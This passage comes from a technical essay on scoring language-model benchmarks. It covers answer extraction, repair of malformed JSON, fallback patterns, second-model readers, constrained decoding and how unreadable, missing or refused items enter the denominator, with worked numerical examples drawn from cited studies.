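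That argument holds for tests of instruction following and for cases where replies go straight to other software, as with the backticks around GPT-4's code. Even then, it holds only if the prompt states the format clearly and the extractor accepts every reply in that format.

Many of the faults described here fail that last condition. The model that wrote its equation in the leaderboard's required sentence had followed its instructions, and so had the one that put a boxed 45 after "Final answer:". The prompt of CyberMetric, another of the audited benchmarks, ends "Always return in this format: 'ANSWER: X'", where X stands for the chosen letter. Gemma-4 returned the literal text "ANSWER: X" on 404 of 500 questions. It scored 4.0% with this prompt and 95.2% under the auditors' standard pipeline, which replaced the placeholder with a clear instruction. It would be odd to call those 404 replies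 a failure to follow the format, even though no extractor could have found an answer in them.

The argument is also misleading when a benchmark is meant to measure something other than formatting, as all eight cybersecurity benchmarks are. Berriche and colleagues therefore used an extractor that accepts any clear statement of the answer. They add that a benchmark for formatting would need a different rule. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also consider formatting an important ability in its own right, but think it should not affect scores for knowledge or mathematics.

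A strict answer format can change which ability a test measures, because it can prevent models from working through the problem. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues told models to reply only with "Final answer:" and the answer, average accuracy on GSM8K was 43.1%. When the models could reason before giving that line, it was 73.6%, the same as with no format at all. A judge model scored all three versions, so the regular expression did not cause the loss.

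Evaluators who care about both knowledge and format can score them separately, as IFBench does with its strict and loose scores. A knowledge test would then report accuracy, using an extractor that accepts any clear answer, and the share of replies in the requested format. Before the run, evaluators can test the extractor on a dozen handwritten replies that follow the prompt but vary in their use of bold type, boxes, colons and brackets. If it rejects any, a low format score cannot be attributed to the model.

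## Repairing malformed output

Even a well-tested extractor will fail to parse some replies. The harness can leave them unparsed or try to repair them. Many harnesses chain several repairs, with the cautious ones first and the speculative ones last.

| Repair | What goes in | What comes out | Assumption | Wrong answer it can create |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripping code marks | Text between rows of backticks | The text alone | The marked block is the answer | An abandoned draft, if there are two blocks |
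| Fixing JSON syntax | JSON that the parser rejects | JSON that it accepts | Only the punctuation is wrong | A shortened list or number |
| Looser patterns | A reply the first pattern could not match | A letter or phrase | Whatever looks like an answer is one | The word "I", read as option I |
| Second model | The reply, sometimes with the question | An answer or "none" | The second model only reads | The second model's own answer |
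| Random guess | A reply with no answer found | One of the options | Credit for luck does no harm | A right answer that the model never gave |

### Code marks

The backticks that spoiled GPT-4's programming score in 2023 also appear around JSON. *Less Is More* (2026), an account of building a small model into a phone app, reports them in most early calls. Removing them is the safest repair, but the harness still has to choose a block if the reply contains several. In *templar* (2026), where models wrote templates for radiology reports, a strict parser rejected 115 outputs, including 17 in which the model had started its answer a second time.

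Removing the marks may also uncover a different fault. Some of the phone app's replies were valid JSON with translated field names, such as "palabra" instead of "word". The parser accepts such a reply, but the program then finds no field called "word", and a harness that logs only syntax errors will not record the failure.

### JSON syntax

A JSON parser rejects the whole reply if one comma or quotation mark is missing. *Evaluating Structured Output Robustness of Small Language Models for Open Attribute-Value Extraction* (Neveditsin, Lingras and Mago, 2025) tested seven open models on extracting information from about a hundred hospital notes in JSON, XML and YAML. A standard parser accepted 80.9% of the outputs from models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, 82.6% from those with 8 billion and 90.3% from those with 14 billion.

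Size mattered less than these averages suggest. The table shows the percentage of outputs that parsed when the prompt asked for anything medically relevant.

| Model | JSON | XML | YAML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 3B | 73.8 | 41.1 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 95.3 | 39.3 | 29.0 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 59.8 | 54.2 | 23.4 |
| Phi-4 14B | 100.0 | 61.7 | 44.9 |

When the prompt asked only for medicines, symptoms or demographic details, Llama-3.1 8B's rate for JSON rose from 59.8% to 97.8%.

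Many of the errors look repairable. Models often left out the quotation marks around a blood pressure such as 128/68, which JSON does not accept as a number. Adding the marks preserves the reading, but a repair that kept only the first number would record 128. Other outputs contained no complete structure, mostly because the model kept repeating itself, and correcting the punctuation would not repair them. These made up 2.4% of the failures with the broad prompt and 45.5% with the narrow ones. Neveditsin and colleagues did not check whether the extracted information was correct, so their figures count the replies that need repair but do not measure how much correct information repair would recover.

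*GutenOCR* (2026) evaluates systems that read text from document images. It passes every reply through json_repair, a library that tolerates unbalanced brackets, missing commas and stray text around the JSON. If the repair fails, the reply gets the maximum error. The evaluation then renames fields to a standard form and trims any box that extends beyond the edge of the image. Trimming changes the answer as well as its syntax, so a box that ran off the page will overlap better with the reference box afterwards.

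Fewer replies need repair if the prompt is clear about the output format. *LLMSR@XLLM25* (2025) describes a reasoning task on which Llama-3's malformed JSON crashed the official scorer. Putting the example answers in marked JSON blocks and asking for nothing but valid JSON cut the share of unreadable outputs from 16% to 2%.

### A list that loses its end

Suppose an item asks for every medicine in a patient's notes, and the reference answer is aspirin, metformin, lisinopril, atorvastatin and warfarin. The model would have listed all five, but it reaches its length limit after writing this:

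`["aspirin", "metformin", "lisinopril", "atorv`

The harness can reject the reply, drop the unfinished entry and close the list, or close the list with the fragment still in it.

| Treatment | Medicines recorded | Precision | Recall | F1 | Log entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict parser | None | – | 0 | 0 | Parse failure |
| Drop the fragment | 3 | 3/3 | 3/5 | 0.75 | Valid |
| Keep the fragment | 4, including "atorv" | 3/4 | 3/5 | 0.67 | Valid |

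Both repairs raise the score, and 0.75 is arguably fairer to the model than zero. But the log now contains a valid reply that omits two medicines, as if the model had overlooked them. An evaluator who counted parse failures would have found the strict parser's zero and raised the length limit. After the repair, there is no parse failure to prompt that check. Truncated numbers are even harder to notice, because a dose of 100 cut off after its second digit becomes a dose of 10.

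If the list held answers to several items from one prompt, the harness could find the missing ones by comparing identifiers. Here the list answers only one item, and the harness has no independent count of how many medicines to expect. The best clue is the stop reason, so the harness should mark the repaired list as incomplete whenever the reply reached its length limit.

*templar* keeps only complete structures, so it doesn't record a cut-off word such as "atorv" as the name of a medicine. But the amount of text recovered is a poor guide to how much is missing. One repaired output contained a list of 1,719 values, only six of them distinct. The model probably repeated itself until it hit the length limit, so the cut may have removed only more repetition.

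Some projects avoid automatic repair. *HUGO-CS* (2026), a dataset of experiments on a metal-coating process, sends articles with unreadable output for manual labelling. A model can also fix the syntax. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) includes a prompt that tells a model to correct only the JSON and preserve the content "character-for-character". The model may still change the content, but a program can check for this by comparing the words and numbers before and after the repair.

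### Looser patterns

When MMLU-Pro's script cannot find "answer is" followed by a letter, it looks for "Answer:" and a letter. If that fails too, it takes the last standalone capital letter from A to J, or picks an option at random if there is none.

The third step can mistake the English word "I" for option I. Take the reply "The answer is \*\*C\*\*. I hope this helps." The first pattern fails because of the asterisks, the second fails because there is no colon, and the third returns I. The third step can also read a refusal that begins "I cannot" as a choice of option I, which earns a point whenever I is the correct answer.

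Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, counted how often each step of a similar chain produced the answer on MMLU-Pro. They replaced the option letters with dashes and asked models to repeat the chosen option in full. Their patterns therefore capture text, which a small model then matches to the most similar option. The third step searches for an option's exact wording, and the fourth takes the last sentence of the reply. The table shows the results as percentages for five of their 13 models.

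| Model | "Answer is" | "Answer:" | Option's wording | Last sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 72.75 | 1.92 | 8.24 | 17.09 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 83.75 | 2.73 | 3.74 | 9.78 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 91.82 | 3.42 | 1.12 | 3.64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.81 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 3.30 |
| Nemotron-Cascade-8B | 99.75 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Fallbacks supplied more than a quarter of the first model's answers but only one in 400 of the last model's, so changing the fallbacks would change the gap between the two models. Nowak and colleagues attribute the DeepSeek models' trouble mainly to formatting, such as missing spaces.

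The chain of fallbacks reached a random guess only once, but this is little evidence of how well it works. Almost every reply has a last sentence, and some option is always the most similar to it, so matching by similarity almost always produces an answer. Measuring the accuracy of each step's answers would be more useful. If a fallback's answers to ten-option questions are right about a tenth of the time, it is no better than random guessing.

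Looser patterns can still recover many answers. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) introduces BenchHub, a collection of 54 benchmarks in which models are asked to put their answers in a LaTeX box. Extraction failed on 97.99% of Gemma-3-4B's Korean replies and 13.33% of its English ones. The BenchHub team wrote better extraction rules for Korean phrasing and re-scored every stored reply.

| Model | Korean failures before | Korean failures after |
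|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 97.99% | 1.14% |
| Olmo-3 7B | 66.77% | 14.81% |
| Olmo-3 32B | 12.64% | 9.28% |

The paper gives failure rates for this change but no accuracies. Since BenchHub counted failures as wrong, Gemma could have scored at most about 2% under the old rules. The correlation between the old and new rankings was still 0.99. With about 15 models, moving one model two places produces that correlation, so the ranking can stay nearly the same even when one model's score is corrected by a very large amount.

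The size of the correction is also uncertain, because another table in the paper lists 43.4% of Gemma's Korean replies as unread. The team inspected 160 of the remaining failures across all models and found a valid answer in only two. This suggests that the new rules miss few answers, but inspecting failures cannot show how often the rules extract a wrong one.

### A second model that reads the reply

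A language model used to extract answers can recognise them in wording that no regular expression covers. If it also knows the subject, it can answer the question itself when the reply does not. Molfese and colleagues tested xFinder, a pair of extractors that receive the question, the options and the reply, for this problem. They wrote ambiguous replies in which no option was chosen, so the correct output was "no valid answer".

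With one set of these replies on MMLU-Redux, a corrected subset of MMLU, the larger extractor chose an option 58.9% of the time, and 68.2% of its choices were correct. A model that had answered nothing would therefore have scored 40%, well above the 25% expected from guessing. The smaller extractor chose an option for up to 96.9% of the replies but was right only 23.1% of the time, about chance. The more capable extractor thus inflates scores more, and replacing an old extractor with a better one could raise every score.

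To trick extractors, Molfese and colleagues built 1,000 replies whose reasoning supported one option and whose last line gave another. The larger extractor flagged 1.9% of them as invalid and the smaller one 0.6%. On ordinary replies, the larger extractor agreed with human readers better than regular expressions did, but real models do contradict themselves.

Pipelines that use both patterns and a second model to read answers need a rule for when the two disagree. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent the same questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through their APIs and their chat websites, and found that API scores were 3.4 points higher on average. For most of the multiple-choice benchmarks, they read each reply with both patterns and gpt-4o-mini, and gave the model's reading priority.

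According to the paper's section on unreadable replies, the patterns could still supply an answer when gpt-4o-mini found none, but in an earlier section such items count as unreadable. One of the printed patterns accepts any letter, capital or small, that follows "answer" and a space. The reply "The answer depends on the context" would therefore count as option D, even though gpt-4o-mini had correctly found no choice in it.

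The pipeline produced a score for 99.9% of 102,048 replies. In a manual audit of 1,280 items, the annotator agreed with the pipeline's reading 98.7% of the time. Apart from a random sample on one benchmark, the audit covered only items that the pipeline had marked wrong or unreadable, so it would seldom catch a misreading that earned a point. The comparison between interfaces is more reliable than the individual scores, because Wang and colleagues converted both sets of replies to plain text and ran them through the same code.

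MedVision's *LLM-judge output parsing* describes a more cautious design. MedVision tests whether models can locate structures in medical images and measure tumours, angles and distances. Its strict parser reads only answers inside a specific pair of tags. A second model then searches the whole reply for the answer. It is not given the image or the correct value, so it has little chance of solving the problem itself. It must quote the sentence that contains the answer. A program finds that sentence in the original reply and reads the digits from there, so the second model cannot introduce a number of its own.

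| Task | Readable with the strict parser | Readable with the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Tumours and lesions | 77.0% | 89.7% |
| Angles and distances | 73.8% | 90.1% |
| Detection | 93.4% | 98.4% |

The share of readable answers from Llama-3.2-11B rose from 14.5% to 97.9% on the tumour task, but this does not measure how many were correct. The second model could still quote an intermediate figure by mistake, and because it is only allowed to add answers, it cannot correct one that the strict parser misread. But each recovered answer is stored with its quotation, so a person can check it in seconds.

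### Random guesses

Guessing has a rationale. A model that writes unreadable replies then scores at least as well as chance, like a student who fills in every box on an exam sheet. Suppose a share *a* of a model's answers are correct, a share *f* of its replies are unreadable regardless of whether they are right, and each question has ten options. The expected score is:

observed score = (1 − *f*)*a* + *f*/10

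With *a* = 80% and *f* = 20%, this gives 0.8 × 80% + 2% = 66%. Counting the unreadable replies as wrong would give 64%, so the guess recovers two of the 16 lost points. The guess also leaves no parse failures in the log.

With four options the guess adds *f*/4, or 5 points in this example. On GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions, *f* = 20% means about 40 guesses, which give the score a standard deviation of 1.4 points. Re-scoring identical replies would then produce a different result unless the harness fixed the random seed. An evaluator who wants to give credit for chance can add *f*/10 or *f*/4 to the score instead of guessing, and report *f*.

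### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding prevents malformed output rather than repairing it. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software rules out tokens that would break a given grammar or JSON schema (a description of the required fields and their types), and the model chooses from the rest. The model cannot omit a required comma, but it can still fill a field with the wrong value, which *The Constraint Tax* (2026) calls "wrong answer, valid schema". The output can still be malformed if it hits a length limit before the closing bracket.

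Output constrained by a grammar can also omit records. In *Right Values, Wrong Places* (2026), models arranged records in a nested JSON structure, grouped by tenant (a customer of a shared system). Without constraints, Gemma 4 12B got 10 of 24 outputs exactly right, and many of the others closed a bracket too early, which misplaced records. A grammar for the nested structure eliminated the misplaced records, but only 11 outputs were exactly right. The other 13 omitted all 24 records of one tenant. With a deeper structure, 23 of 24 outputs had the same omission. When the grammar also specified the number of tenants, all 24 outputs were correct for both structures. A grammar can prevent an omission if it includes the right count, but on many benchmarks the count is part of the answer.

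Researchers disagree about whether constraints make answers worse. *The Constraint Tax* argues that a rigid schema can leave a small model too little room to work through a problem. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) offers a proof that the constraint does no harm if the prompt and the expected format stay the same. In the simplest case, the model always picks its most probable token. If its free output would have been valid, the software never rules out the token the model would pick, so the output is identical. Only invalid outputs change, and a strict parser would have given those zero anyway.

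Both can be right. A schema with no space for reasoning may lower accuracy even if the software doesn't enforce it, as the answer-only prompts did on GSM8K. The argument about invalid outputs also depends on the strict parser. A tolerant extractor might have found a correct answer in the unconstrained output, in which case the constraint could lower the score.

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) tested enforcement with the prompt unchanged, on 115 items based on audio.

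| Model | Valid JSON, free | Valid JSON, enforced | Correct values, free | Correct values, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 95.6% | 23.7% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 77.3% | 86.9% | 19.0% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.9% | 80.8% | 18.0% | 17.3% |

The changes in accuracy are about what we would expect if enforcement affected only whether the output was readable. If accuracy had changed in proportion to the share of valid JSON, the last column would show 26.3%, 21.4% and 16.7%. The sample is small, and the benchmark does not explain why GPT-5.4 produced less valid JSON with enforcement. In the benchmark's main tests, all 21 models produced valid JSON more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right.

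### Adding a repair between two runs

Suppose an old model answers 80% of a benchmark correctly and its successor 75%. Each writes 15% of its replies, right and wrong alike, in a form the strict parser cannot read. After the first run, someone adds a repair that correctly reads four-fifths of those replies, leaving 3% of all replies unreadable.

| Model | Strict parser | With the repair |
|---|---|---|
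| Old | 68.0% | 77.6% |
| New | 63.8% | 72.8% |

The published scores would be 68.0% for the old model and 72.8% for the new one, an apparent gain of almost 5 points. Within either column, the new model scores 4 to 5 points lower. The evaluator can get the missing figure by running the new code on the old replies, if the harness stored the full replies and not just the extracted answers.

The whole repair chain has to match between the runs being compared, including the order of the steps, any random seed, and the second model and its prompt. MedVision found that its second model gave different readings from run to run, even on identical hardware with randomness switched off. It therefore keeps the readings as the permanent record and does not combine readings made with different prompts. It also publishes the strict and repaired results side by side, so readers can see how much of a change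 comes from the repair.

Using the same repair code for both models is necessary but may not make the comparison fair. If the evaluator wrote the code after studying the new model's failures, it will probably recover more of the new model's replies than the old model's. Basing the code on examples of both models' failures reduces this bias.

Re-scoring old replies cannot correct for a switch to constrained decoding, because the constraint changes the replies themselves. The evaluator has to run the old model again with the same constraint to compare the two models.

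## How missing and unreadable items are counted

Retries and repairs rarely recover every item, so at the end of a run the harness must either include each item without a usable verdict in the total or leave it out. This choice alone caused the largest score change that Berriche and colleagues measured in the cybersecurity audit.

### Two scores from one run

Suppose a benchmark has *n* items, the harness gets no usable verdict on *m* of them, and the model gets *c* right. Here "missing" covers replies that never arrived and replies that the harness could not read. The other *n* − *m* items are the answered ones. Two scores are common:

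- *c*/(*n* − *m*), the score on answered items, which leaves the missing ones out of the total
- *c*/*n*, the fixed-total score, which counts them as wrong

The true score is the share of items the model would have got right if every item had received a verdict. It lies between *c*/*n*, if all the missing answers were wrong, and (*c* + *m*)/*n*, if they were all right. These bounds differ by *m*/*n*, the share of items missing, so at 95% coverage they are 5 percentage points apart.

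An old version of a model might get 800 of 1,000 items right with none missing, while a new version gets 738 right with 100 missing.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Score on answered items | 80.0% | 82.0% |
| Fixed-total score | 80.0% | 73.8% |
| Bounds | 80.0% | 73.8% to 83.8% |

The new version is 2 points better by one rule and 6.2 points worse by the other. The old version's 80% lies inside the new version's bounds, so we can't tell from these figures which is better. The new version would score higher than the old one if it had got at least 63 of the 100 missing items right.

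How far the score on answered items is from the truth depends on those 100 items. If *a* is the accuracy on answered items and *b* is what the accuracy on the missing ones would have been, the true score is ((*n* − *m*)*a* + *mb*)/*n*. Subtracting this from *a* gives:

score on answered items − true score = (*m*/*n*) × (*a* − *b*)

If the new version would also have got 82% of the missing items right, its score of 82% is correct. If it would have got only half of them right, the score is 0.1 × (82 − 50) = 3.2 points too high. The true score is then 78.8%, and the new version is worse than the old one.

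The fixed-total score is too low by (*m*/*n*) × *b*, or 5 points in the same case. The score on answered items is more accurate whenever *b* is more than half of *a* (here, above 41%). This is the best argument for leaving missing items out, and it often holds, but an error of 3 points is still enough to reverse the comparison.

Comparing the new version's 82% on 900 items with the old version's 80% on all 1,000 mixes a difference between models with a difference between sets of questions. Scoring both versions on the same 900 items removes that problem. If the old version got 50 of the 100 missing items right, it got 750 of the other 900 right, or 83.3%, and is ahead of the new version. If it got 85 of the missing items right, it scored 79.4% on the other 900, and the new version is ahead. In either case, the new version may still have lost the items it would have done worst on.

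The bounds account only for the missing answers. Sampling error adds further uncertainty, with a standard error of about 1.3 points for a score of 80% on 1,000 items.

### Three kinds of missing items

Whether *b* differs from *a* depends on why the items went missing, and statisticians distinguish three cases.

In the first case, the loss is unrelated to the item or the answer. If a harness sends items in random order and a rate limit rejects a tenth of them, the lost items are a random sample. The score on answered items is then right on average, and the fixed-total score is a tenth too low.

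In the second case, the loss depends on something the evaluator can see, such as the subject or length of the item. Statisticians confusingly call this "missing at random". For example, if an account runs out of credit partway through a benchmark sorted by subject, the results for the last subjects will be missing.

If a fault loses more items from one group than another, the evaluator can correct the score by scoring each group separately and weighting the groups by their original sizes. Suppose a benchmark has 500 easy items, of which the model gets 90% right, and 500 hard ones, of which it gets 60% right. If a fault loses 100 of the hard items at random, the score on answered items is 690/900, or 76.7%. Weighting the two groups equally restores the correct score of 75%.

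*An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Qu, Heng and colleagues, 2026) uses a more elaborate method that can serve the same purpose. Its statistical model gives each language model *i* an ability θ*ᵢ*, and each item *j* an easiness *bⱼ* and a discrimination *aⱼ*, which measures how sharply the item separates strong language models from weak ones. The chance of a right answer rises with *aⱼ*θ*ᵢ* + *bⱼ*. The fit uses only the answers that exist, so a language model gets no extra credit for losing its hardest items. The method needs results from many language models on the same items, and most of the paper's data came from 2,211 language models.

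*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains an example of how a visible feature can mislead. Models handled tasks such as choosing an apartment for a group whose preferences were partly unknown, and had to decide whether to act, ask a question or propose loosening a requirement. The open model GPT-OSS-120B lost 185 of 8,640 replies to the length limit, 149 of them on the largest of three problem sizes and only one on the smallest. The paper breaks down half of the tasks by size. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the paper's counts.

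| Problem size | Missing, of 1,440 | Fixed-total score | Score on answered items | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 84.3% | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 6 | 15 | 85.5% | 86.4% | 86.5% |
| 8 | 77 | 80.8% | 85.4% | 86.2% |

Accuracy falls by almost 5 points from size 6 to size 8 when measured over the fixed total, and by 1 point when measured over answered items. The two sets of bounds overlap. The model finished fewer of the large problems, but these results do not show that it reasoned worse about them.

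In the third case, the loss depends on the outcome. A stuck model may keep writing until it hits the length limit, so the harness cuts off more wrong answers than right ones, even among problems of the same subject and size. The Terminal-Bench agents that ran out of memory while already going wrong are another example. The score on answered items is then too high, and weighting by subject or size cannot fully correct it.

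The missing answers can also be correct. Nearly all of Llama-3 70B's unreadable replies on GSM8K were right, so leaving them out would have given a more accurate score than counting them as wrong, whatever the model's accuracy on the other items.

An evaluator can check for the second kind of loss by comparing the share of missing items across subjects, lengths and sizes. The evaluator cannot rule out the third kind from the results file, because the evidence would be in the missing verdicts, and has to read the unreadable replies by hand or run the lost items again.

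### Two readable answers out of 1,000

In one task of CTI-Bench, one of the audited cybersecurity benchmarks, the model reads 1,000 descriptions of software vulnerabilities and must name the type of weakness behind each, using a code from a standard list. The scoring leaves unreadable answers out of the total.

Two of Gemma-4's 1,000 answers were readable and both were correct, so it scored 2/2, or 100%. Counting the 998 unreadable answers as wrong gives 2/1,000, or 0.2%. If every answer had been readable, the score could have been anywhere between these two figures, so the run gives almost no information about how well Gemma-4 does the task. It scored 70.9% with the standardised pipeline, which used new prompts and new replies.

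The 100% is more misleading next to Gemma-4's 9.5% on SecEval, which keeps every question in the total. A reader would conclude that the model was perfect at classifying weaknesses and nearly useless at general security questions. Under the standardised pipeline, it scored 78.3% on SecEval, slightly better than it did on classifying weaknesses.

A less extreme version of the fault affected nine of the ten models on AthenaBench's task of rating how severe a vulnerability is. The released code drops any rating it cannot parse. When Berriche and colleagues kept those ratings and gave them the worst possible mark, the nine models' scores fell by a median of 55.9 points and by as much as 85.4. A score cannot fall by more than the share of answers that move to zero, so at least 55.9% of the median model's ratings must have been unreadable. Its original score was based only on the minority that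 the code could parse.

Leaving out unreadable answers is defensible when there are few of them and the extractor is probably at fault, because a bad extraction pattern is not evidence about the model. The published score should then come with its coverage, so that readers can see, for example, when a score of 100% is based on only 0.2% of the items.

### A score above the upper bound

The score on answered items always lies within the bounds when a benchmark scores each item separately, but it can fall outside them when the benchmark scores items in groups.

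Li and colleagues arranged their tasks in groups of three matched pairs. In each pair, one task calls for action and the other for a question or a loosened requirement. On one of their measures, a group earns credit only if all six decisions are right. The table shows GPT-OSS-120B's results on the full set.

| Unit | Units with a missing reply | Fixed-total score | Complete units only | Upper bound |
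|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single decisions | 2.1% | 83.46% | 85.29% | 85.60% |
| Matched pairs | 3.9% | 70.12% | 72.95% | 73.45% |
| Groups of six | 10.0% | 34.86% | 38.73% | 36.53% |

The score on complete groups is 2.2 points higher than the model could have reached if every missing answer had been right, because most of the incomplete groups had already failed. If one of a group's six replies is missing and another is wrong, the group fails whatever the missing answer would have been. The upper bound counts such groups as failures, but a rule that keeps only complete groups discards them along with their wrong answers.

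Of 1,440 groups, 1,296 were complete, and 502 of those (38.73%) were fully correct. The other 144 had at least one missing reply. Only 24 of them could still have been fully correct, so the fully correct share of all groups could be at most (502 + 24)/1,440, or 36.53%. The remaining 120 were certain failures, and counting only complete groups left them out of the total.

The incomplete groups were also worse than the rest. Of these, 83% contained an observed error, compared with 61% of complete groups, even though the incomplete groups had fewer replies in which an error could appear. Li and colleagues warn against treating the complete replies as an unbiased substitute for the full set. They count the cut-off replies in the total as failed deliveries, not as reasoning errors, and publish all three scores.

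The first column of the table also shows that losing 2.1% of the replies left 10% of the groups incomplete. An evaluator who looked only at the share of lost replies would have underestimated the share of incomplete groups nearly fivefold.

### Four denominators for the same run

The new version's 100 missing items might consist of 60 unreadable replies, 25 refusals and 15 failed requests. With 738 right answers and 162 wrong ones, the version would get a different score under each of four rules for counting the missing items.

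| Items left out of the total | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 738/1,000 | 73.8% |
| Failed requests | 738/985 | 74.9% |
| Failed requests and refusals | 738/960 | 76.9% |
| All missing items | 738/900 | 82.0% |

Each of these rules has defenders. The evaluator can let readers calculate whichever score they prefer by publishing the five counts, because the other scores cannot be calculated from "82%" alone.

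### Counting everything against a fixed total

*JMed48k* (Xun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the strictest rule, counting refusals, unreadable answers, failed requests and missing results as wrong. The benchmark is built from 11 Japanese licensing examinations for doctors, nurses, pharmacists and other health professions, and the study tested 21 models on 12,484 questions.

The main argument for counting unanswered questions as wrong is that a model should not be able to raise its score by declining the hard ones. A model that answered only the 100 questions it was surest of, and got 95 right, would score 95% on answered items but less than 1% on the full set of questions. Licensing exams also give no marks for a blank. The rule also keeps the total constant, so every model is scored on the same questions.

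The argument is convincing for refusals but weaker for server timeouts, because an exam candidate would not have to accept being marked wrong for a technical fault. Xun and colleagues store a description of the error with each failed request, so they could separate timeouts from refusals later without running the models again.

They left out 93 questions because the health ministry had withdrawn them or had not published a single usable answer. The total is still fixed because the exclusions depend on the official answers and are the same for every model, so no model can gain by failing to reply.

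Keeping the total fixed by counting blank answers as wrong can still distort an experiment. Xun and colleagues asked models 2,579 questions with images and again without them, to measure how much the models relied on the images. Without the images, some GPT-5 models occasionally replied that the figure was missing and left the answer blank. That reply is sensible but counts as wrong, while a model that guesses will sometimes be right. The images will therefore seem to matter more for a model that declines to guess. Xun and colleagues kept the rule for their main results and ran a separate check in which they made the models guess.

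### Separating the model's failures from the harness's

Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), counts an item in the total only if scoring produces a verdict on the model. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* excludes items where the evaluation pipeline had an error and "unscored" items, where scoring finished without producing a verdict.

The policy illustrates this with four samples, Inspect's word for items.

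| Sample | What happened | Value | In the total? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right answer | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | Wrong answer | 0 | Yes |
| 3 | Error during scoring | None | No |
| 4 | Unreadable verdict from the grader | Not a number | No |

The accuracy is 1/2, or 50%. Dividing by a fixed total would give 25%, and the bounds are 25% and 75%. The result also depends on whether the evaluator has set Inspect to score partial work when a sample fails. With that setting on, if sample 3 had failed while the model was still working and the partial work was wrong, the sample would have counted in the total and the accuracy would have been 1/3.

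Unreadable text can count differently depending on whether it came from the model being tested or the grader model. Inspect marks an item incorrect when the tested model's reply does not match the required pattern, but unscored when the grader's verdict does not match, because the grader is part of the measurement process. The standardised pipeline in the cybersecurity audit similarly counts unreadable answers as wrong but drops an item from the total if the request to the grader fails.

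| Event | JMed48k | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in an unreadable format | Wrong | Wrong |
| Refusal or empty reply | Wrong | Wrong |
| Failed request | Wrong | Left out |
| Unreadable grader verdict | Does not arise | Left out |
| No usable reference answer | Left out for every model | Left out |

It is hard to justify taking a point from a model because another model wrote a garbled verdict. Inspect stops the whole run at the first error by default, so errored items drop out of the total only if the evaluator has chosen to let the run continue.

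The weakness of this approach is that the failed text does not always show the cause. A badly chosen stop sequence can leave an empty reply, as happened with Qwen3.6 on RedSage-Bench. Inspect's policy would normally count that reply against the model, although the harness caused it. Unreadable verdicts may also depend on the reply. If long or muddled answers are more likely to confuse the grader, leaving out items with unreadable verdicts will inflate the scores of models that write such answers.

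Inspect's counts of scored and unscored samples exclude errored samples, which are recorded elsewhere, so an evaluator who calculates coverage from these counts can overestimate it. In the example, two samples were scored, one was unscored and one errored. Coverage is one-half, but leaving out the errored sample gives two-thirds.

Repeated runs can hide losses. Suppose Inspect runs an item twice, and the grader's verdict is "correct" the first time and unreadable the second. By default, Inspect averages only the readable verdicts, so the item gets full marks and isn't counted as unscored. Coverage by item is 100%, even though half of the verdicts are missing. Counting the verdicts for each item on the benchmark's own list is safer.

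### Refusals removed before scoring

Some evaluators remove refusals before scoring. This is common in studies of bias, where a tool classifies each reply as prejudiced or not. The argument for removing them is that a reply such as "I can't assist with that request" contains almost nothing to judge, so scoring it adds noise.

In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) examined what this step removes. They gave three small open models prompts about Americans and North Koreans, many of whom had a history of mental illness. One set of prompts asked how the model would feel about a situation, such as renting a room to the person, and the other asked what action to take. Each set produced 360 replies. The filter removed 154 genuine refusals, all from Llama 3.1 8B.

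| Llama's refusals | American prompts | North Korean prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about feelings | 20 of 60 | 43 of 60 |
| Questions about actions | 33 of 60 | 58 of 60 |

In the second set, the filter kept 27 of Llama's replies about Americans and two about North Koreans. Llama's treatment of the two groups differed most obviously in the replies that the filter removed, which nobody scored.

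Including the refusals in the scores did not help. Kashif and colleagues tried seven scoring tools, and those that could tell biased replies from unbiased ones mostly rated a polite refusal as unbiased. Without refusals, one judge flagged replies to the first set's North Korean prompts 2.38 times as often as replies to the American ones. With refusals included, the ratio fell to 2.03, so Llama appeared to treat North Koreans better, although it refused the North Korean prompts more often.

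Neither denominator works here, because a refusal is a separate outcome that a bias score does not measure. Kashif and colleagues recommend publishing each group's refusal rate beside the bias score for the remaining replies. We cannot tell from the study how common the problem is, because only one model refused, and sanctions on North Korea, rather than nationality, may have triggered its refusals.

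The filter was also an extractor, and it could misread replies as other extractors do. It searched for phrases such as "I can't", but at first it recognised only the straight apostrophe, and Llama had written 20 of its refusals with a curly one. All 20 were replies to North Korean prompts. Without a correction, they would have stayed in the data as ordinary replies, and the ratio between the groups' refusal rates in the second set would have been 1.15 instead of 1.76.

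### When one lost reply can spoil sixteen

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on simple tasks such as counting the mugs in a picture. Of 58,752 replies, 5,823 failed, but only five of those failures were harness errors, such as a malformed response or an exhausted quota. About 95% of the failures were wrong answers, and most of the rest were refusals or replies that hit the length limit.

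Their main measure, family pass^4, is nevertheless very sensitive to a lost reply. The benchmark has 136 families of four similar prompts, and each model answers every prompt six times. A family's score is the chance that all 16 replies are correct when four are drawn at random from each prompt's six. For a prompt with *k* correct replies, the chance that all four drawn are correct is the number of ways to choose four from *k* divided by 15, the number of ways to choose four from six. The family's score is the product of these chances for its four prompts.

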